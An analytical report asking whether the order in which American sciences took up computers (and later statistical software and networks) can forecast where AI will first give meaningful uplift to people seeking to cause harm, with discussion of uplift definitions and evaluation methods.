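# Does the spread of computing across the sciences predict where AI will first help people do harm?

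## The question and the terms it needs

Digital computers reached American universities in the 1950s and 1960s. Aldighieri and Malpassi found in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (2026) that fields that had relied on hand or mechanical calculation adopted them first. Artificial intelligence is now spreading through the same fields and well beyond them. Some people will want to use it to steal, deceive or kill, and some of those fields hold knowledge that would help them. If there is a reason computers spread in this order, it may also apply to AI, and the order may help predict where AI will first give such people real help.

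A forecast of this kind would help with decisions that cannot wait. Developers have to choose which dangerous abilities to test for before they release a model, and governments have to choose what to protect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A ranking of dangers based on history would at least be available in advance. It is harder to say whether the ranking would be right, partly because "spread", "help" and "first" each have more than one meaning.

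### How a technology spreads

Economists class the computer as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many fields use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those fields. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet among its examples. Such a technology is seldom much use without complementary assets, which are the skills, equipment, data, materials and organisation that people need to benefit from it. A laboratory that bought a computer in 1955, for example, could do little with it unless it employed someone who could program it. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of AI in scientific publications, concludes from the economic literature that control of these assets, more than access to the technology, often determines who benefits.

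Diffusion is the process by which users take up a technology over time, and the diffusion order is the sequence in which fields do so. Much of the economics of diffusion goes back to corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why farmers in some parts of the United States had switched to hybrid seed years before farmers elsewhere. Almost everywhere the share of acreage under hybrids traced an S over time, rising slowly at first, fastest near the middle, and slowly again as it approached its final level. Farm machinery and doctors' use of new drugs followed similar curves. The usual formula for the S is the logistic function:

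P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

P(t) is the share of users at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The slope, b, sets how fast the share grows. It takes four years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5. The year in which the share reaches half its ceiling is m, and raising m shifts the curve later without changing its shape.

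Suppose two fields both have a ceiling of 100 percent and a slope of 0.5, but one reaches its midpoint in 1960 and the other in 1970. In 1965 the early field is at about 92 percent and the late one at about 8. By 1980 both are above 99 percent, and someone who looked only then would see no order. The order can also change over time if the slopes differ. A field with a slope of 1 and a midpoint in 1961 starts behind the early field and overtakes it in 1962. The early field is ahead by date of first sustained use but behind by share of users in 1963, so any claim about which science came first depends on the measure.

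Griliches also wanted to know why the starting dates differed, which is the part of the work that matters most for a forecast. Hybrid corn was more a method of breeding than a single product, and breeders had to repeat the work for each locality. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches showed that seed producers entered the richest markets first. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers started later partly because good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Once farmers could buy the seed, how quickly they switched depended on how much each farm stood to gain. A scientific field may likewise adopt a technology late because nobody has built the version it needs, or because its members see little benefit in the version they have.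 In the first case, one new product could end the delay within a year or two.

The curve alone cannot separate these cases. Looking back on this research, Griliches was "not entirely happy" with a formula in which time is essentially exogenous, so that the share rises simply because the years pass. Inferring an order for AI from the order for computers requires assuming that the causes of the starting dates also apply to AI, and the logistic function does not include those causes.

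### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means. If p₁ is the chance that someone completes a task with AI, and p₀ is the chance that the same person completes it with search engines, textbooks, forums and ordinary software, then uplift is p₁ − p₀. A model may answer every question in a field correctly and still give no uplift if a competent search would have found the same answers.

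Early work on AI misuse often left out the second quantity. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) cites a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not compare the chatbots with tools such as Google, so it could not show whether the chatbots had added anything.

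Institutions also define "uplift" differently, so two organisations that report it may have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI safety institute uses the term only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and when it has, it meant an improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison.

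Even with an agreed definition of uplift, the baseline has to be chosen carefully. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares people who have a model with people who have only public tools (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Marginal risk, a related idea, also includes existing models in the baseline, as Bengio and colleagues define it. A new model might therefore add almost no marginal risk over last year's model even though AI as a whole gives a great deal of uplift. This report asks when AI first helps people do harm, so the relevant comparison is with no AI. That comparison gets harder to run every year, because participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway.

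The size of the difference also depends on who the person is. Novice uplift refers to people without training in the field, and expert uplift refers to people who already have it. Researchers choose where to draw the line. For biology, Gupta and colleagues require their non-experts to have passed at least one relevant college course and exclude anyone who has finished a degree in the subject. For nuclear science, they set no minimum and allow at most two courses. Someone who meets the biology rule is much less of a novice than a random member of the public.

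Uplift can be larger for novices by one measure and larger for experts by another. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success at some task from 1 percent to 3 percent, and an expert's from 60 percent to 75 percent. The novice's chance triples, but the expert gains 15 percentage points while the novice gains only two. Which gain matters more depends on how many novices and how many experts want to do harm, and in most fields nobody knows either number well. A trial on one group also doesn't establish how much AI helps the other.

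### The domains to compare

A dual-use domain is a field of knowledge or technique that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Six of them make up the comparison:

- cyberattack, which draws on the same skills as the authorised testing of a company's defences;
- fraud and influence operations, which share their methods with sales, advertising and political campaigning;
- biology, where work on pathogens serves vaccines as well as weapons;
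- chemistry, where the same holds for industrial and medical compounds;
- nuclear weapons, which have much of their physics in common with power reactors;
- missiles, which have much of their engineering in common with space launchers.

The first four correspond roughly to the misuse chapters of Bengio and colleagues' report, which separates fraud from influence and combines biology with chemistry. Nuclear weapons and missiles belong here because they are where the idea is easiest to prove wrong. Both depend heavily on calculation, so a forecast that simply copied the order in which fields took up computing would place them near the front.

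### What "first" can mean

Suppose a model passes a difficult examination in one domain, and in another the police arrest someone who used a chatbot to commit a crime. It is not obvious which domain came first. Goldstein and Sastry's framework helps by dividing misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply it does so, and how it compares with the alternatives. Observed use is whether anyone uses it that way.

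Claims about uplift rest on evidence of four grades, which cut the stages a little differently:

1. *Test scores.* A model answers a fixed set of questions or attempts a fixed set of tasks.
2. *Controlled trials with people.* Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI and compare the results.
3. *Observed use by wrongdoers.* AI companies, journalists or investigators find people using AI for a harmful purpose.
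4. *Harm attributed to that use.* Someone traces an actual loss or injury to the act, with grounds for thinking that AI made a difference.

Goldstein and Sastry place tests and trials together under performance. The two are worth separating because uplift concerns human users, and a test doesn't involve any. Use is also distinct from harm, since a swindler may write a hundred letters with a chatbot and collect no money.

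Test scores are easy to obtain and often available before a model's release. They can be too high if the model saw the answers during training, or too low if the testers failed to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. Trials address the question more directly, but Gupta and colleagues, for instance, have specialists grade written plans, and writing a good plan falls well short of carrying it out. Observed use shows what wrongdoers actually do, but the sample is biased because people who misuse AI try to hide it. A company can monitor traffic on its own servers, but there is no such record for a model that anyone can download. Goldstein and Sastry add that collecting more cases may make the bias worse if the hidden cases differ in kind from the known ones.

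These weaknesses affect the six domains unequally. Researchers have sent letters, some written by AI, to 7,132 American state legislators and counted the replies, which is a fair field test of one kind of influence operation. A comparable test with a pathogen would be unethical. In nuclear science, so much of the relevant knowledge is restricted that outsiders can hardly write a good test. The number of attempts also affects how soon harm shows up. Fraud is constant, so even slight help to each fraudster will soon leave traces, but attempts at mass killing are so rare that large uplift could exist for years without a single case. A domain can therefore rank first on test scores and last on observed harm, or the reverse, so a forecast that doesn't specify a level of evidence is almost impossible to prove wrong.

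### The three links of the forecast

The forecast depends on three links between four orderings of scientific fields: by when they took up computers, by when they take up AI, by when AI gives people who intend harm uplift in them, and by when misuse in them comes to light.

*From computing's order to AI's order.* A field that took up computers early probably has digital data and people who can program, and both should make it easier to adopt AI, meaning to use it as a research method. Early use of computers would not predict early adoption of AI if AI removed a different obstacle from the one computers removed, or needed fewer complementary assets such as data and programming skills. General-purpose technologies do not all spread in the same way. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors than information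 technology did. *This Time Is Different* argues that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is close to "plug-and-play", so that a scientist needs neither a computer scientist as a partner nor much training. That argument fits AI assistants, the general models that people use through plain language, much better than it fits specialised AI models, which are trained on one field's data, such as protein structures, and usually still take expertise to use. The order in which fields took up computers could therefore predict where specialised models spread but not where assistants do.

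Predicting help for wrongdoers from a field's use of AI assumes that whatever helps the field's scientists will also help someone who wants to abuse the field. But the two may need help with different things. A working scientist has a laboratory, colleagues, lawful suppliers and tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey. Someone without these gains little from a model that speeds up the analysis of experiments they cannot perform. Wrongdoers can also adopt AI before scientists do, because some crimes, such as confidence tricks, require no science.

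*From help to observed misuse.* Uplift leads to a recorded case only if someone wants to do the harm, chooses AI over the methods they already know, gets past the safeguards and is found out. Analysts have misjudged such conditions before. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would let Soviet spies into US networks. The danger that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

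Each step in a chain of predictions can hold fairly well while the chain as a whole predicts poorly. A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from 1 when they are identical, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when they are reversed. If computing's order correlates with AI's at 0.7, and AI's order correlates with the order of uplift at 0.7, the correlation between computing's order and the order of uplift can still be as low as −0.02, which is essentially no relation. The chain then has a further step, from uplift to observed misuse. Conversely, the first and last orders might match even if the steps between them are weak, through luck or some cause outside the chain, but a forecast that came true that way would be a poor guide to the next case.

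## Which sciences took up computers first, 1945 to 1970

The forecast starts from which sciences took up computers first and why. Until the mid-1940s, scientists did their arithmetic by hand, with desk calculators or with punched-card machines, and one large problem could take a team months or years. Some laboratories had a differential analyser, a mechanical device that solved certain equations and needed an operator's attention between steps. In 1946, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC, a programmable electronic computer that ran about a thousand times faster than earlier machines. From 1945 to 1970, computing speed rose roughly 100,000-fold.

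### Access to a machine

A scientist needed a computer nearby as well as a use for one. The American and British governments commissioned many of the earliest machines from universities, and the first of these calculated firing tables for new munitions, as Denning recounts in *The Computing Field* (2008). A UNIVAC I, an early commercial model, was harder to get, since it cost $1.5 million to buy in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars, and took up 382 square feet. Aldighieri and Malpassi count 16 universities that had a computer before 1955, 12 of which had built their own. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and George Washington University got theirs in 1951, and the last research-intensive American university to get one did so in 1969.

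When a university got a computer depended a good deal on chance. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, as a gift from the manufacturer. The gap of five and a half years between these comparable universities is weak evidence of what their scientists wanted, but it lets economists compare a university that had the machine with one that was still waiting.

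Once a university had a computer, most of the campus could use it. Shared computer centres housed just over half of all installations, while engineering departments had 11 percent and physics and astronomy departments 9 percent. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much academic research, encouraged sharing by making university-wide access a condition of its grants. Using another university's machine was a poor substitute for having one on campus. In 1965 Oregon State University complained to the Foundation that its link to a computer in Los Angeles carried data for at most 90 minutes a day, and that its staff were travelling there to correct their programs.

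Shared computing centres matter for the forecast because they gave different fields similar enough access to computers that differences in use partly reflect need. If a chemist and a sociologist could use the same campus machine and only the chemist did, the difference probably lay in their work. Access was not perfectly equal, since engineers and physicists more often had their own machines.

### Finding computers in old papers

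Aldighieri and Malpassi built their record of installations from 82 surveys of the period, which they checked against university archives. It covers 2,200 computers at 184 American universities. Documents give the installation date for 74 percent of the computers. For the rest, they used the year the machine first appeared in a survey, so any error makes the date too late. They then matched the universities to OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly papers sorted into 26 fields and 252 subfields.

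Scientists who used a computer in the 1950s usually mentioned it in print, so a keyword search works well. Searching for terms such as "digital computer", "electronic brain" and the programming language Fortran finds 2.27 percent of the papers with searchable text. Adding the word "computer" raises the figure to 4.86 percent, but may include some papers in which the computer was a person employed to calculate. As a check, Aldighieri and Malpassi had language models classify 1.3 million full texts, which put the share at 3.45 percent. On papers labelled by hand, the keyword search had an F1 score of 0.93 and the language models 0.97. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and equals 1 when there are none.

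Both methods count papers that only mention computers as well as papers that use them. Of the papers that the language models flagged, 63 percent used a computer as a tool and 29 percent referred to one only in passing. The text is also missing for about 60 percent of the papers in the catalogue. These problems don't necessarily distort the order of the fields, but they could if, for example, social scientists wrote about computers more often than they used them.

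### Calculation before computers

The physical sciences, which in this catalogue include engineering, mathematics and computer science, produced more than 70 percent of the papers that mention computers but only 40 percent of all searchable papers. The social sciences came next, and the life and health sciences lagged well behind. Among individual fields, mathematics, engineering and the decision sciences, which include operations research, started early. Computer use in mathematics was concentrated in numerical analysis and statistics, and in physics it was heavy in nuclear and high-energy work. Although mathematics was among the first fields to use computers, by 1980 its share of papers mentioning them was fairly low.

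To explain this order, Aldighieri and Malpassi measured how much each field had calculated before it had computers. They searched papers published from 1940 to 1944 for terms that indicate numerical work: hand computation, slide rules, brands of desk calculator, methods for solving equations step by step, and statistical techniques such as least squares. A field's calculation intensity is the share of its papers that contain such terms. They plotted this against the share of the field's papers from 1960 to 1964 that mentioned computers, and fitted a straight line.

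R² expresses how closely the points follow such a line:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three fields have calculation intensities of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and computer shares of 2, 4 and 12 percent. Predicting the average share, 6 percent, for every field gives errors of 4, 2 and 6 points, whose squares add up to 56. The best-fitting line predicts shares of 1, 6 and 11 percent, with errors of 1, 2 and 1 points, whose squares add up to 6. R² is therefore 1 − 6/56, or about 0.89. It ranges from 0, when the line predicts no better than the average, to 1, when the line passes through every point.

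Calculation intensity predicts computer share with an R² of 0.72 across the 26 real fields, which is high for a single predictor measured some twenty years earlier, and 0.36 across the 252 subfields. Knowing calculation intensity cuts the typical error in guessing computer share by nearly half for a field, but only by a fifth for a subfield. If both quantities followed bell curves, which is a rough assumption for shares like these, the field that had calculated more would have the higher computer share in about 82 percent of randomly chosen pairs. For subfields the figure would be about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

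The relationship is weaker among subfields than among fields, partly for arithmetical reasons. A field contains about ten subfields on average, and their peculiarities tend to cancel out when combined. Subfields are also small. If one published 200 searchable papers in the early 1940s and four of them mentioned calculation, one more such paper would raise its score by a quarter. Aldighieri and Malpassi also point out that nearly all subfields in the life and health sciences had done little calculation and made little use of computers, which leaves hardly any variation for a fitted line to explain.

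A forecast of misuse has to distinguish between specialties within a field. Knowing that medicine or chemistry as a whole will adopt a tool early doesn't help much in predicting adoption in the few specialties whose techniques could do serious harm. The fit is also weakest in the life sciences, where the concern is biological weapons. Early computer use hardly makes sense as a predictor for cyberattacks, because network intrusion did not exist before computers. OpenAlex retroactively classifies papers from the 1940s as computer science, but according to Denning the first computer science departments were founded in 1962, at Purdue and Stanford.

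It is also unclear what the keywords measure. A paper that contains "desk calculator" almost certainly involved laborious arithmetic, but the list also includes "differential equation", "sample size" and "data analysis", which can appear in papers that involved little calculation. A high score may therefore mean that a field lacked calculating power, or only that its members were comfortable with mathematics and so found programming easier to learn. Both explanations predict the same order of adoption for computers, but they could predict different orders for AI.

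### Three methods short of arithmetic

The histories of particular sciences favour the first explanation. Aldighieri and Malpassi give three examples of scientists who set out what they wanted to calculate years before anyone could do it.

*Weather prediction.* In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a full method for calculating weather forecasts. It divides the atmosphere into cells, starts from the measured state of the air in each, and repeatedly uses the laws of physics to work out the state a few hours later. By hand, this took far longer than the period being forecast. Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann made the first successful forecast of this kind in 1950, on ENIAC. Instead of Richardson's full scheme, they solved a much simpler equation that treats the atmosphere as a single layer, so meteorologists had simplified the problem while engineers were building the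 computer.

*Quantum chemistry.* The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that quantum mechanics supplied the laws of chemistry in principle, but that the equations were "too complicated to be soluble". Chemists wanted to calculate the properties of a molecule from those laws without using experimental data. According to Aldighieri and Malpassi, Boys made the first such calculation in 1950, on the EDSAC computer at Cambridge. A year later Roothaan rewrote the equations as operations on matrices, or tables of numbers, which suited computers. The laws had been known for two decades, but chemists worked out much of the practical method as computers developed.

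*Protein crystallography.* A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, and each spot corresponds to a wave. Adding the waves together, which is called Fourier synthesis, gives a map of where the atoms are. People could do the sums by hand for small molecules, but proteins produce far too many spots. In 1958 John Kendrew used the EDSAC computer to work out the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. It was the first protein structure in three dimensions, and Kendrew shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Max Perutz. The work also needed a method that Perutz had found only a few years earlier. The spots show how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, and Perutz showed that adding heavy atoms to a protein crystal made it possible to work out the alignment.

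An observer in 1935 who looked for sciences slowed by arithmetic might well have picked all three. Predicting when the breakthroughs would come would have been much harder, because each depended on further scientific work as well as on a computer.

The references in ordinary papers also fit this pattern, which matters because three famous successes are too few to show that it was general. Aldighieri and Malpassi compared papers that mention computers with others by the same authors, on the same topics and from the same years. The typical reference in the computer papers was slightly more recent, but the oldest was 1.3 years older. Across the sample, the oldest reference averages about 20 years old. The oldest references in the computer papers were also more likely to be "sleeping beauties", works that other scientists had largely ignored for years before citing them heavily. The 1.3-year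 difference is modest, but it is in the direction we would expect if computers let people return to old problems.

### What followed an installation

Universities began publishing papers that mention computers almost as soon as they had one. Ten years later, the average university was publishing about 25 more such papers a year than it would have without a computer, out of some 228 searchable papers. To find out whether computers also changed the amount and quality of research, Aldighieri and Malpassi combined three comparisons: before and after an installation, between subjects that had calculated a lot and those that had not, and between universities with a computer and those still without one.

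Suppose calculation-heavy subjects at a university with a new computer go from 100 papers a year to 130, while its other subjects go from 100 to 110, so the gap grows by 20 papers. At a university without a computer, the heavy subjects go from 100 to 115 and the others from 100 to 105, so the gap still grows by 10, perhaps because the government was paying for more physics everywhere. The remaining 10 papers are the estimated effect of the computer. A donor who paid for more research in every department would not change this estimate. Hiring a group of physicists in the year the university bought its computer would, but this is less of a worry because computers often had their own sources of money, such as gifts and equipment grants.

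By this method, computers raised the output of calculation-heavy subfields in the physical sciences by about 15 percent relative to other subfields within ten years, and citations per paper by about 22 percent. In the social sciences, the increases were 10 percent for output and 32 percent for citations per paper. The results for the life and health sciences were close to zero or too noisy to interpret, as expected, since past calculation was only weakly linked to computer use in those sciences.

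Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the effect separately for each subfield in the physical and social sciences. In subfields near the 90th percentile for how much they had calculated, publications rose by about 31 percent and citations per paper by about 51 percent. Near the 10th percentile, the gains were 17 and 24 percent. The differences between subfields are more reliable than the gains themselves, because a university that was growing for other reasons would show gains in every subfield. In slides from March 2026, a month before the working paper, they reported smaller gains, with publications up 24 percent near the 90th percentile and 10 percent near the 10th, and citations up 29 and 12 percent. Subfields that had calculated more gained more in both versions, but the size of the effect depends on choices that Aldighieri and Malpassi were still revising.

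Adoption also varied among individual scientists. Even when a computer was open to the whole campus, researchers who were already doing well were more likely to use it. Before their universities had a computer, future users had published about 22 percent more papers than their colleagues and received about 60 percent more citations, after adjusting for field, university and career age.

### Why the gains came faster than with electricity

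Economists usually expect the benefits of a general-purpose technology to come slowly, and the economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example. In 1900, steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories (Devine 1983). Electric motors reached a similar share only in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Productivity growth took just as long to speed up. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades manufacturing output grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure.

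The delay came largely from the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, and owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor, because a firm could then build a light, single-storey factory and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Few owners would scrap a serviceable factory to do this. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and that higher wages and a more stable workforce helped in the 1920s, so even a willing owner would have gained less by moving sooner.

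Aldighieri and Malpassi explain why gains arrived within years of a computer's installation by pointing out that scientists had much less to rebuild than adopters of electricity did. The university had bought the machine and hired people to run it, and a crystallographer with a pile of unfinished sums already knew what to calculate. The explanation is convincing, though the contrast with electricity is less sharp than it looks. Aldighieri and Malpassi measure the delay from when a computer reached a particular university. Measuring from ENIAC adds as much as 23 years of waiting for a machine. They also count papers and citations, whereas David and Wright measure output against inputs. The number of authors in calculation-heavy subjects rose along with the number of papers, so some of the extra research came from extra researchers.

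If the explanation is right, the order in which the sciences took up computers is less useful to a forecaster than the rule behind it, which is that a tool spreads first where people already know what they want to do and lack only what the tool provides. Aldighieri and Malpassi apply this rule to AI and expect the largest gains in fields whose particular bottleneck it removes, more than in those that adapt fastest.

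### A fit to the past

Aldighieri and Malpassi drew their line after the fact, with both sets of numbers in front of them, and they chose the keywords knowing what computers had turned out to be good for. One keyword, "Monte Carlo", is a method of calculating with random numbers that got its name only after the war. The result held when they varied the years at both ends and the way of detecting computers, so it does not depend on one lucky choice, but every variation uses the same history. A proper test would fix the keywords in advance and apply them to a country or a technology that was not used to choose them.

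With only 26 fields, a single unusual one can also strongly affect the fit. Computer science papers mention computers almost by definition, so if that field also scored high on calculation in the early 1940s, it alone could raise R² noticeably.

The result is more credible because its predictor was a natural choice, not one found by searching through hundreds. In 1945, someone could reasonably have guessed that a calculating machine would appeal most to people who calculated. How many would want one was harder to guess. Howard Aiken, who had designed one of the first large calculating machines at Harvard, said in the late 1940s that there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers. Someone could have made a sensible guess about the order in which sciences would adopt computers and still been wildly wrong about the scale, and anyone preparing for misuse needs to know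 both.

The data also leave out much of early computing. The comparison between fields uses only papers in English, and the estimates of how computers affected research cover only American universities. Companies, government agencies and weapons laboratories also had computers, but much of their work never appeared in a journal. A count of published papers also leaves out the secret calculations that many scientists did for the war from 1940 to 1944. The comparison between universities with and without computers ends in 1969, because by then every university in the sample had one.

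## How statistics and packaged software changed the order

By 1970 most scientists at large American universities could reach a computer, but they still had to write a program or find someone to write one. Over the next twenty-five years, cheaper machines, ready-made programs, shared databases and networks removed much of that work, and scientists in fields that had calculated little before the war took up computing too. No published count appears to rank all the sciences through these decades the way Aldighieri and Malpassi do for the earlier ones. The evidence is patchier and consists of histories of single fields, studies of academic networks, and surveys of the methods in a few journals.

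One reason for the gap is that searching for the word "computer" becomes a poor way to measure computer use as computers become ordinary. Thelwall and Maflahi, in *How Important is Computing Technology for Library and Information Science Research?*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 58,513 articles. Between about 1975 and 2013, the share containing "computer" or "computing" fell from 20 percent to 5 percent. The share containing any of 768 computing terms rose steadily from 1986 to 2000 and then settled at about two thirds. Someone who searched only for the first two words would wrongly conclude that the field was using computers less, even as it came to depend on them. Thelwall and Maflahi found that computing mattered much less in education and communication, but three subjects are too few to establish an order. They also point out that researchers don't mention most of their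 uses of computers, such as typing an article in Microsoft Word.

### Ready-made programs

In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-8, a minicomputer that a single laboratory could afford, for about $18,000. Personal computers followed in the late 1970s. Packages of ready-made programs spared many users from writing their own. Three of the best known came from outside the physical sciences. BMD, from the University of California, Los Angeles, was for biomedical research. SPSS, which began at Stanford in 1968, was for the social sciences. SAS grew out of work on agricultural experiments at North Carolina State University.

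Suppose a sociologist has asked 1,000 people 20 questions and wants to run a multiple regression, which estimates how one answer varies with each of the others while the rest stay the same. The first step is to multiply each person's answers together in pairs, including each answer with itself. That takes 210 multiplications per person, or 210,000 for the whole survey. At ten seconds each on a desk calculator, they would take about fifteen 40-hour weeks. A computer of the 1960s could do them quickly, but only after someone had written and checked a program. With the SPSS package, the sociologist could type a few lines naming the variables instead of writing a program, but still had to choose the right method and understand the result.

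Medical journals give some idea of what followed. Arnold, Braganza and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Trends in the Journal of the American Medical Association*, examined 361 articles from 1990, 2000 and 2010. The share naming SAS rose from 5 to 49 percent, but much of that rise came from researchers becoming more likely to name the software they used. In 90 of the 133 articles from 1990, they had evidently used software without naming it, compared with only one of the 106 articles from 2010.

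The methods themselves are better evidence. Multilevel modelling, which handles data in groups such as patients within hospitals and is impractical by hand, rose from 2 to 32 percent of articles. Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death, rose from 14 to 43 percent. Two tests that people can do with a pocket calculator changed much less. The t-test, which compares two averages, went from 21 to 26 percent, and the chi-square test, which compares counts, went from 41 to 48 percent. We would expect this pattern if software had made the harder methods practical, although better training and stricter editors could have produced some of it.

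### Biology's late start

Biology had computer enthusiasts long before it had much use for computers. The historian Joseph November describes in *Biomedical Computing* (2012) how the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, paid for computers in the early 1960s, hoping to make biology more exact. Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, urged biologists to state more of their problems mathematically. In 1962 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the LINC, a small computer that a researcher could keep beside an experiment and connect to the instruments. Physiologists who recorded electrical signals from nerves found it useful, but most biologists kept working without a computer.

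Hallam Stevens, in *Life Out of Sequence* (2013), explains that these early efforts mostly disappointed because the computers and the habits that came with them suited problems a physicist could reduce to equations, which few biologists had. In his account, computers became important in biology only when biologists began asking questions that involved large amounts of data.

The data came from protein and DNA sequences. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and DNA is a chain built from four kinds of base, so a biologist can write either as a string of letters. Margaret Dayhoff, who worked with Ledley, used computers to piece together protein sequences from overlapping fragments, and in 1965 she published an atlas of the sequences then known. There were only a few dozen, so a patient reader could compare many of them by eye.

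Similar sequences often have a common ancestor and do similar jobs, so a biologist with a new sequence wants to know what it resembles. In 1970 Needleman and Wunsch published a method for lining up two sequences. It puts one along the top of a grid and the other down the side, then calculates the best score for reaching each square, adding points for matching letters and subtracting them for gaps. A computer can easily fill in the 90,000 squares needed for two sequences of 300 letters, but doing it by hand would be tedious.

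Two fast methods of reading DNA appeared in 1977, and sequences began to accumulate. In 1982 the National Institutes of Health began funding GenBank, a public database that physicists and biologists had started at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. GenBank held fewer than 700,000 letters of DNA at the end of 1982 and about 50 million at the end of 1990. Comparing one 300-letter sequence with the whole database by the grid method would have meant filling in about 200 million squares in 1982 and 15 billion in 1990.

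BLAST, a search program published in 1990, avoided most of that work. It breaks the new sequence into short runs of letters, looks for those runs in the database, and extends each promising match in both directions while the score holds up. It misses some distant relatives but is much faster. It also estimates how many matches at least as good would turn up by luck:

E = K m n e^(−λS)

E is the expected number of chance matches, m is the length of the new sequence, n is the length of the database, and S is the match's score. K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring rules. The expected number of chance matches grows tenfold when the database is ten times as long, and falls exponentially as the score rises. A biologist could paste in a sequence and read a ranked list of matches without writing a program or deriving the formula.

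By then biology had a severe shortage of computing, but the shortage was new. In 1940, arithmetic was not holding most biologists back. The lack of a fast computer became a problem for many biologists only after the sequencing methods of 1977 produced more DNA letters than anyone could compare by hand.

This history complicates Jon Agar's argument in *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006) that scientists adopted computers only where they already had methods and tools for computation. The claim fits crystallography and weather forecasting well. It fits sequence searching only if "computation" includes comparing and filing strings of letters, which Dayhoff's readers could do with a pencil. This broader definition is reasonable, since computers handle symbols as readily as numbers. But nearly every field compares and files something, so the broader the definition, the less the claim helps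 predict which field will be next.

### Who gained from networks

Scientists also began using computers to communicate with each other. BITNET, which linked the City University of New York to Yale in May 1981, let scholars in any subject send e-mail and files between campuses. Economists have records of when each university joined, so they can make the same kind of comparison as with computer installations.

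Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals to follow 270 American universities from 1981 to 1991. They checked whether each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities published together more often once both had joined the network. After adjusting for factors such as research spending and the number of doctorates, they found that collaboration rose by about 40 percent. Most pairs never worked together, so this amounts to roughly one extra collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 pairs that the network connected.

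The increase was uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three equal tiers by their earlier federal research grants. Pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university became 133 percent more likely to collaborate, and the increase was largest when the two were close together. Middle-tier universities also published more papers after joining, while those in the top and bottom tiers did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at top universities could now send data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis, which let each side do the work it was equipped for.

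Universities chose when to join, so ambition might explain both the network connection and the papers. That is less likely given that collaboration did not increase when only one of the two universities had joined, and began to rise only after both had. Since the study counts papers in a fixed set of journals, it cannot show whether engineers as a whole did more research.

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions. Access to BITNET made no clear difference to the average scientist's output. It was associated with 17 percent more papers a year for scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th, and 6 percent more at those ranked lower. Scientists at the top 25 published no more papers with access, but their papers appeared in journals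 with an average citation score 11 percent higher. Access was also associated with about 13 percent more papers by women, which Ding and colleagues attributed to women being less free to move or travel for work.

The average effect is less certain than these differences. The journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010), covers 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and reports that BITNET raised productivity overall. In both versions, women and scientists at less prestigious institutions gained most.

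Early adoption and large gains went together when computers spread, but not when BITNET did. Nearly all of the top 25 institutions had joined BITNET within about five years, while about half of those outside the top 50 still had no connection in 1990. Yet the top institutions gained least in number of papers. Their scientists already had good colleagues nearby. Scientists at mid-ranked universities had the training and some of the equipment but lacked such colleagues, and BITNET connected them to colleagues elsewhere. Those at the weakest institutions often lacked training and equipment too, which would explain why they gained less than the middle group. A forecast based on who adopts a technology first would therefore have missed the scientists whose output changed most.

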